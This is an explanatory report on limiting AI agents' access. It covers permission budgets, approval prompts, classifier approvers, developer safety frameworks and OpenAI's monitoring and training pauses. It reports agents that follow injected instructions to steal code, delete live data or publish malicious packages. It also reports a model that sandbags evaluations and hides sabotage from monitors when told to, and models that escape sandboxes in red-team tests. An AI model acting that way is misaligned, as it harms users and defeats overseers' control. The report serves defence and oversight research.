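Suppose a coding agent has read comments from the public and must repair a failing build. Borrowing read access to the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Borrowing read and write access uses (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because writing to a public repository adds a second property. If the agent borrows read access for six minutes, adds write access for another six and then returns both, it uses 93 units, including a small penalty for asking twice. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would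 use 240.

The researchers also simulated an agent that follows an attacker's instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before the budget blocks a ninth. It can't publish anything because the session already has untrusted input and private data, and the ceiling blocks the third property. That block remains after the agent gives up its access, since the code may still be in its context. The fixed ceiling therefore prevents the theft, and the elastic part limits how much the agent can read.

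The simulation's numbers are illustrative, so it can't show how often the scheme would block legitimate work. An attacker could also drain the budget to stop an agent from working, or find out which files are sensitive from how much the scheme deducts for using them. Anyone with a good reason to move private code to a public repository would need a special exception.

The scheme also assumes that models respond to prices. The privilege-label test that Parkinson and colleagues ran on ToolPrivBench later that month offers some evidence that they do. With labels and an instruction to prefer limited tools, the share of scenarios in which GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool too early fell from 5.7% to zero, and DeepSeek-v3.2's share fell from 18.6% to 0.9%. When the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, the labels still kept most of their effect on the two small models they tried.

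The effect on task completion varied by model. With both the labels and the instruction, completion fell by about five percentage points on Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B but rose by 15 points on DeepSeek-v3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but without help it completed only 20% of scenarios because it usually stopped after three temporary errors and reported the failure. The instruction, which included advice to retry, raised that to 32%.

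Labels alone sometimes increased the use of powerful tools. With them, DeepSeek-v3.2 tried more of the limited tools first, but the share of scenarios in which it eventually used a powerful one rose from 63% to 71%. Labels and instructions take so little effort that they are worth adding, but the harness still has to block dangerous calls. Nobody has yet tested how models behave when the harness enforces the budget.

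### Harm within the rules

An agent can cause harm without exceeding its permissions. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that renews an expiring document-signing subscription so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would probably have checked with someone first, and conventional software would have stopped because the case fell outside its rules.

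No permission system can fix a vague task by itself. "File my expenses" might or might not include disputing a wrong charge with the hotel. If the rules forbid it, the agent returns an unfinished job, and if they allow it, the agent may start a quarrel in the employee's name. Iyer and Babu acknowledge this limit in their tool-hiding method, which does not prevent an agent from misusing a tool it was legitimately authorised to use or passing it bad parameters.

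Small permitted actions can also add up to harm. If nobody checks claims below €50, an agent that misreads a currency symbol could file a hundred wrong ones without breaking a rule. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, identify limiting the combined effect of many actions as one of the main unsolved problems. A cap on the monthly total would catch these claims, but a cap is harder to write for data an agent pieces together from many harmless searches.

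Permissions can also combine across agents. One agent might maintain the list of approved suppliers, and another might pay any supplier on the list. Neither can pay a false supplier alone, but together they can. Parisel proposes drawing an arrow from one agent to another when the first can write something the second reads, or when the two can exchange messages. A reviewer sets a threshold to keep only the arrows with far-reaching consequences, then follows them to see everything an agent could influence. This would reveal the connection between the two supplier agents, but the method is theoretical and has not been tested in the field, and in a large company it could produce more warnings than anyone has time to check.

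The limits also depend on the software that enforces them. Iyer and Babu's method assumes that an agent cannot call a hidden tool by guessing its name. Progent has a mode that users can add without changing the agent, but it does not cover tools built into the agent. The elastic scheme can count only permissions that its own software issued, so an old password stored inside a tool falls outside the budget. Before relying on any of these systems, a company should list every route by which the agent can act and try the forbidden ones.

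### What OpenAI and Microsoft advise

Much of the advice that OpenAI and Microsoft published for companies in the summer of 2026 agrees with the research. OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence, and Microsoft warns customers not to rely on prompts in place of hard limits. The PocketOS agent ignored its written rules, and in the privilege-label tests even the best combination of labels and instructions left some models using powerful tools in most scenarios. The AgentDojo results also give good support to the companies' advice to allow only approved tools and give them narrow permissions.

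In OpenAI's example of a coding agent, several limits work together. A file in the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The agent may be fooled, but the repository's rules block both changes, and the agent's credential lets it propose code but not merge it. The agent can still waste time or suggest something harmful, but the damage doesn't reach the live product.

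The tests measure whether an attack succeeds, so they don't measure the main benefit of giving an agent a separate identity, which comes after something has gone wrong. Railway could not distinguish the PocketOS agent's request from one sent by an ordinary script, which is the kind of problem a separate identity would fix. Microsoft also tells customers to practise disabling an agent and undoing its changes, which is sensible even if nobody has measured its effect.

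Microsoft's advice to analyse permissions in combination is harder to put into practice. Its example is an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and code, where each connection looks low-risk by itself. The research includes the Rule of Two for a single session and Parisel's theory for groups of agents, but no well-tested tool that a security team could run.

The studies also suggest that a company should plan for the drawbacks of limits from the start. Microsoft describes teams that grant an administrator role to get a trial working and never narrow it. A limit that doubles the delay or blocks one legitimate task in ten gives people a reason to grant broad access and leave it in place. For routine work, the best tradeoff is probably fixed rules on the tool-call arguments that could do the most damage, enforced by the service that holds the money or data. These rules add almost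 no delay and apply even when the agent has been fooled.

Relatively few developers seem to use such limits yet. In interviews with 35 developers for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), nine described controlling what their agents could access, and eight described limiting which tools agents had or how they could use them. The sample is small, and some of the others may have had limits they didn't mention. One developer had replaced a fully adaptable agent with a predefined workflow. The loss of flexibility may not matter for a standard expenses claim, which follows the same few steps every time.

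## Can human approval of each action be relied on?

Several limits on agents, including Progent and Meta's Rule of Two, fall back on a person. The most familiar version is the approval prompt, which gives a user who understands the task's purpose a chance to stop a mistake before it happens.

Human approval of each action only works if the user reads the request, understands its effects and is prepared to refuse, which gets harder as the number of requests grows.

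### Two hundred prompts a day

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions every day in response to prompts. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week in it, or four hours per working day. A developer who received 200 prompts in those four hours would see one every 72 seconds on average.

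In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people took an average of 142 seconds to approve or deny 18 actions by a simulated assistant, or about 8 seconds per action. At that pace, 200 prompts would take about 26 minutes. But Yan's requests were short and in plain English, and a shell command takes longer to understand. If each prompt took 30 seconds, the 200 prompts would use up 100 minutes of the four hours, not counting the time it takes to get back to other work. A developer in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of having an agent.

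Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure). In a year of 230 working days, the developer gets 46,000 prompts, 46 of them dangerous. Someone who approves everything without reading it makes the right decision 99.9% of the time. Clicking yes is a sensible habit to learn from that experience, and telling people to be more careful is unlikely to break it.

### Anthropic's figures for its own product

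Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the requests are presumably fine. The company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

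If the developer with 200 prompts a day caught 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 and 5% after that, they would catch 8% overall, or about 4 of the year's 46 dangerous actions. Real developers may do better, because the testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the agent that the prompts interrupt, and it published the experiment to explain why it was replacing the prompts.

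Many users already let agents act without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of this rise may be due to users finding the setting they had wanted from the start.

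Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Most of this supervision seems to be about getting the work right. Stepping in also requires time to react, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

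Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. Unattended runs have probably become longer since then. By August, the robotics company Nuro had research agents working overnight.

The same study's most encouraging finding for people who want fewer prompts is that only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared to be irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. The sample came from Anthropic's public interface for developers, not from Claude Code. Claude classified each call separately and often couldn't distinguish real actions from tests.

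### Studies by other researchers

Many programmers also say they don't read permission requests carefully. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers connect this to older findings that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them, and that people took less notice of security warnings after seeing them repeatedly.

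Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, from reading secrets to running destructive commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

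Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though heavier use may explain part of it. Both surveys relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, which probably make those habits sound better than they are.

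Yan's experiment measured behaviour directly, with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve every action still allowed 40% of these. Some of these approvals were reasonable, because a user may welcome an unrequested phone call to check on a flight. Nearly everyone approved that call, and the figure is 32% without it.

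In another group, a model let eight harmless actions through, and people reviewed only the other ten, including all seven that went too far. They approved 46% of the seven. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 therefore didn't make people more careful, although 18 is too few to tire anyone much.

### Commands that nobody can judge by reading

Even an alert user may lack the information needed to decide. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command for deleting temporary files and rebuilding a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the user sees the same approval prompt whether it will remove the temporary files or the source code and its entire history.

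Their system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files it changed, what secrets it read and what it tried to contact. A second model compares this record with the user's request, and the harness keeps or discards the changes. On 682 tasks with a hidden danger, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. In a second test, Caper blocked only 1% of harmless commands that looked identical to dangerous ones.

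A person could also use such a report. Wu and Wermke's survey found that developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to allow several risky kinds of action, perhaps because they had something concrete to check. But a trial run can't show everything. Caper switches off the network during the trial because restoring an old copy of a folder can't undo a message or a payment.

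### Asking only when it matters

Instead of prompting constantly, an agent can ask for approval only before actions that can't be undone. It can edit files and run tests freely in a project with saved versions, but it asks before it deletes live data, pays someone, sends a message or publishes anything. If Anthropic's 0.8% figure applied to the agent with 200 requests a day, the user would get one or two prompts a day, and spending five minutes on each would take less time than 200 quick clicks. The actual number of prompts would probably be higher, because Anthropic's sample includes harmless calls that would never have triggered one.

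Whether an action can be undone depends on the system around it. Deleting a volume through Railway's older interface was a disaster in April, but it became a nuisance after the company added a 48-hour delay. Each undo function a company builds therefore removes a reason to ask a person for approval.

People can easily overestimate what they can undo. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. People are more likely to report disasters, so this is not a typical rate, but the cases show that ordinary file changes can be irreversible when nobody has a backup. Reading can also have irreversible consequences, because a leaked password cannot be made secret again.

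Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The user gets prompts only for sensitive files, then reviews the changes at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. Sandboxes also reduce prompts, because the harness doesn't need approval for commands that can't affect anything outside the sandbox.

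### A second model as the approver

Anthropic introduced Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it screens actions:

1. The harness allows tools that only read, and edits inside the project folder, without further checks.
2. A classifier model reviews everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages and files. The agent therefore can't talk it round, and a stranger's text doesn't reach it directly.
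3. A quick first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check reasons about the flagged calls.
4. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user.

The second check trades safety for fewer interruptions. The first check alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. With both checks, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls but missed 17% of harmful ones. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

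Anthropic's later test was more favourable. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that it had shown to the 1,053 testers.

Outside researchers got much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files, and checked each action against a list of what the agent was allowed to change.

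| Test | Unwanted actions approved | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, dangerous commands | 86% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, same commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, Anthropic's own records (March) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, vague requests | 54% | 37% |
| Codex, vague requests | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code, vague requests | 80% | 31% |

The tests are too different to compare directly. Anthropic's 0.4% covers everything its employees' agents did, most of it routine, while the independent study focused on deletions and other changes where permission was in doubt. The sample was also small, with 24 unwanted actions for Claude Code.

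More importantly, the classifiers often lacked the information needed to judge an action correctly. In 132 of the 143 unwanted actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the user might have wanted only their own files deleted but not said so. Stronger classifier models didn't reliably help, as would be expected if only the user knew the missing information.

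### Approving the bounds once

The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating whose files the agent could change and in which part of the system. When the classifiers judged the same actions again, Claude Code's approved 8% of the unwanted ones, and the other two approved 20% to 26%. None of the three blocked more than 3% of the legitimate actions. When the agents restarted the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no unwanted actions in 384 runs.

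This is good evidence for setting a task's limits before it starts. It is a best case, though, because the researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key, while an ordinary user has to think of the restriction first.

Showing people a plan may help them review what an agent intends to do. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, before they have turned to something else. Many of the rejections are probably about design rather than safety, but they show that people are reading the plans.

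General rules written in advance seem to work less well. A third group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task, and they then approved 67% of the actions that went too far. Yan had expected such rules to give people more control. It is much easier to say which files an assistant may delete this afternoon than whether you would ever want it to delete something.

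### Where approval is worth having

Approval works well for actions that are rare, hard to undo and easy to understand from the prompt, when the user has relevant information that the software lacks. Good examples are emailing every customer, paying a new supplier when the prompt shows the name and amount, and deleting a live database that the prompt identifies by name. Approval works poorly for long commands, actions that come every minute and anything whose effects depend on files the user hasn't seen.

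Anthropic argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in that position, but the independent studies support it, and a law that requires human oversight may do little more than make people click "approve". The company also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends running the mode in isolated environments.

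Human approval can't replace limits on an agent's access, because an action approved by mistake can do whatever that access allows. The developer who lost a website's database to `migrate diff` might well have approved the command, since its name sounds harmless. Read-only access would have stopped the command even if the developer had approved it.

In the earlier invented example, the first model's two harmful actions a year cost the company $2 million if the agent could reach production. If staff caught 13.6% of harmful actions, as the paid testers did, the loss would still be about $1.7 million. A classifier that caught 89% would reduce it to $220,000. Confining the agent to the test system would reduce it to $1,000 without anyone reading approval prompts, and the few requests that needed production could then go to a person with time to consider them.

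## How do AI developers tie access to measured capability?

The company that uses an agent chooses what to connect it to, but the model's developer first decides who may use the model and what it can access while the developer trains, tests and runs it. Restricting who may use the model can keep one that is good at finding software flaws away from criminals. Even when every user is trustworthy, the model's own errors and misbehaviour can do harm, and limiting what it can access protects people from them.

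Many developers have published safety frameworks, which set out in advance what precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. These frameworks are much more detailed about who can use a model than about which computers, browsers and devices the model can access.

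### Thresholds in three frameworks

The frameworks are built around *capability thresholds*, each of which describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. The developer tests for that capability, and a model that crosses the threshold needs extra precautions. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, September 2025).

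| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research |
| What a crossing triggers | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | Safeguards against weapons misuse, alignment tests and public risk reports, depending on the threshold | Better protection against theft of the model, and a review of a safety case before release |
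| Limits on tools, networks or credentials | Listed as examples of possible safeguards | Restrictions on models inside AI companies, as a recommendation to the industry | No fixed limits |

OpenAI defines two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting important software flaws. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

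In an appendix to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lists limits on internet access, tools, credentials and files as ways to contain a misaligned model, but no capability threshold requires any particular limit. The framework requires least privilege once a model reaches High capability, but this rule mainly governs which people can access the company's systems and models. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

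Anthropic's sabotage threshold is unusual because it depends partly on how much access AI systems have. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. A model could therefore cross it without becoming more capable, because a company gave it more access. Anthropic recommends that developers respond by dividing up their internal systems and restricting what models do there, among other measures. It expects to meet the overall standard itself but says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. For this threshold, it plans to publish reports every three to six months describing its models' capabilities, its monitoring and the remaining risk.

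None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cybersecurity, although hacking ability was the company's reason for its most restrictive release of 2026.

### Mythos for some, Fable for everyone

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding them. The evidence was therefore stronger for the danger that prompted the restriction than for the benefit to defenders with early access.

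In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

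Anthropic had outlined this arrangement well before it had such a model. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), in October 2024 the company was developing a tiered system in which it would check a partner's trustworthiness and intended use before adjusting the usual safeguards.

The split controls which users can get help with dangerous subjects. It does much less to limit ordinary access, since a Fable customer can connect the model to a live customer database without applying to anyone. Vetting users also can't prevent harm that no user intended. For example, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a test run by Anthropic and its own contractor.

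### The first "Critical" model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the internal changes made in response, including isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. OpenAI also paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

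OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the AI Security Institute's December tests supported it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer once the browser opened a file. The model also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system.

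Two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public. The framework allows the release of a model at the highest danger level if safeguards reduce the risk enough, and OpenAI judged that they did. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests that used tricks to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first gave the most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported, and planned to extend them to more defenders later.

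OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went for those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a test modelled on a known incident gives weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour.

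OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is less reassuring about monitoring. Astra controlled its written reasoning better than Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI stresses that Astra was following instructions when it did this, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

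On 29 September OpenAI (2026) added a section to Astra's safety documentation on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra and "built to handle everything". Less than eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had responded to Astra's Critical rating by tightly restricting the model's tools and network access inside the company. For customers, the rating mostly led to refusals, monitoring and restrictions on who could use certain features.

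OpenAI's latest overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, shows the same division. It emphasises sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at public release. This is partly reasonable, because a model in training may not have finished its safety training, while a released one has, but the released model also encounters far more live databases.

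### Permission to use tools

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI made monitoring a condition of using tools at certain capability levels. The requirement applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. From 7 August it applied whenever Astra used tools, including in everyday internal work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it works:

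1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If they find something worrying, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's tool calls, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the concern surfacing.
4. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

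The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. OpenAI later extended similar monitoring to all public use of Astra with tools. If the monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a prompt to review the action, but a task running through the developer interface stops.

Pausing an agent an hour after a concern arises could interrupt attacks like those on the AI Security Institute's test network, but it would be far too slow to prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS. Real responses can take longer. In September, Stan (2026) reported that OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an agent that had reached the internet from a training sandbox.

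OpenAI therefore tightened the isolation as well. Its August rules require stronger sandboxes for code that models write, and network controls designed so that one compromised component isn't enough to reach the internet. By November it was training models offline, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. For research runs, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This shortens the delay after the order, but when the order comes from a person, someone must first notice the problem and decide to act.

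### Two pauses in training

OpenAI's first pause followed the July breach. The company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored access one type of work at a time. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and look for evidence that the models were behaving as intended. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place. The company said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face alone. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's framework already committed it to pausing at Critical.

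The second pause came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by KQED that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. This condition is much vaguer than a list of controls, and OpenAI alone decides when it has been met.

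Three days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* made the more definite proposal that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework. Developers who adopted the practice would have to explain why a particular model was safe enough for a particular training environment, which capability thresholds alone don't establish.

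In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company was resuming frontier training with stronger defences. It had used its strongest models to attack its own containment, and they had found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. The attacks exposed weaknesses in the barriers, but the procedure is encouraging because OpenAI was looking for weaknesses deliberately instead of learning about them from another company.

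Anthropic responded more narrowly to its own incidents. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, but it did not pause training as OpenAI had. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. That is a reasonable defence of its released products, but it is less convincing for testing, because Anthropic had switched off some of those guardrails in the tests that went wrong.

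### What developers disclose about their agents

Safety frameworks mostly assess models rather than the agents customers use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that most developers publish little about the safety of their agents. The researchers collected public information about 30 prominent agents and asked the developers for corrections.

The survey found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no testing by outsiders for 23. Developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with an especially high level of autonomy.

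A developer may test an agent thoroughly and keep the results private, but then customers can't assess them. Most of the agents ran on models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so the agents' developers could cite the model developer's safety tests. Those tests would not show whether a particular agent's approval prompts worked, or whether its harness kept a database password away from the model. The index predates the incidents of summer 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published a great deal since.

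### Tests that understate what a model can do

A threshold only helps if the developer notices when a model crosses it. OpenAI tries to measure the most a model can do by testing a version that rarely refuses, with the highest settings and the best available harness. It still treats the result of any one round as a "lower bound" because people keep finding better ways to use the same model.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts saw the July attack on Hugging Face as a sign that OpenAI's models had already reached Critical. The evidence is mixed, since an unreleased model did most of the damage and Sol later failed every run on the AI Security Institute's network. But a test of a single agent would also have missed what the agents in the July attack could do together.

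Anthropic has also had difficulty measuring its models' capabilities. In 2024 it admitted that some of its early evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason in writing before answering. By February 2026 the company found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, and its assessment relied more on subjective judgement than it liked.

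Both companies have responded by acting before they are certain. OpenAI restricted Astra when it could not rule out a Critical rating, more than three weeks before it confirmed that rating. Anthropic promised a report on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. When tests are uncertain, acting early is better than waiting for a clear result, though it will sometimes delay a model that was safe.

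### Rules that developers can rewrite

Developers set their own thresholds, judge whether a model has crossed them, and can change the rules. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Most of the changes were small, but the February version was a complete rewrite.

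The earlier policy committed Anthropic to keeping its own models' risks at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as softening an earlier agreement to pause development when a model proved too capable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

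Anthropic replies that the danger depends on what all developers do. If only the careful ones pause, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says it can still pause whenever it sees fit. It has also promised to delay development if necessary when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. GovAI concluded that, on balance, honesty about these constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but that the effect will depend on how Anthropic and its competitors behave.

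A related clause in OpenAI's framework says that OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. In August its chief executive, Sam Altman, took a firmer position in a post quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). He wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

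Competition is a stronger argument against pauses than against limits on access. A developer that stops training for a year may fall behind for good, while one that trains its models offline loses some time and computing power but protects itself whatever its rivals do.

OpenAI's pauses show that a voluntary framework can influence a company even when following it is expensive. They also show that the framework was unfinished. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. In May 2026, the company still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but it had not made the update when Astra arrived in August. OpenAI had to work out many details of its response after it already had the model.

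### Customers' connections and downloaded models

A developer can measure a model thoroughly and still know very little about what it will be given access to. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment if a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model makes the previous assessment out of date. But OpenAI may not know when a customer gives an agent the password to a payroll system.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments divide the responsibility by requiring developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they each control. This makes sense for credentials, since only the customer can easily tell whether a password opens a test database or the live one. OpenAI can also point out that its monitoring still covers Astra inside customers' products and can stop a task there.

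However, the customer usually knows the least about what a new model can do. A developer could ask customers to reconfirm an agent's most powerful permissions whenever they switch it to a model that has crossed a higher capability threshold. None of the three frameworks requires this, so Astra can still inherit the access a company gave to a weaker model.

Developers have even less control over open-weight models. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor it or take it back, and whoever has it can train it to stop refusing requests. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face breach. Releasing a powerful model to selected defenders first therefore gives them a temporary head start, and its value depends on how many flaws they fix before attackers have a similar model.

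## What do governments and standards bodies ask for?

A law binds developers until a legislature changes it, whereas they can rewrite their own safety frameworks. As of December 2026, very few laws specified what agents may access. Existing laws mostly regulated particular uses of AI or set disclosure requirements for large developers. The American bills on agents were still in Congress, and the most detailed guidance on access was voluntary.

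### Laws already passed

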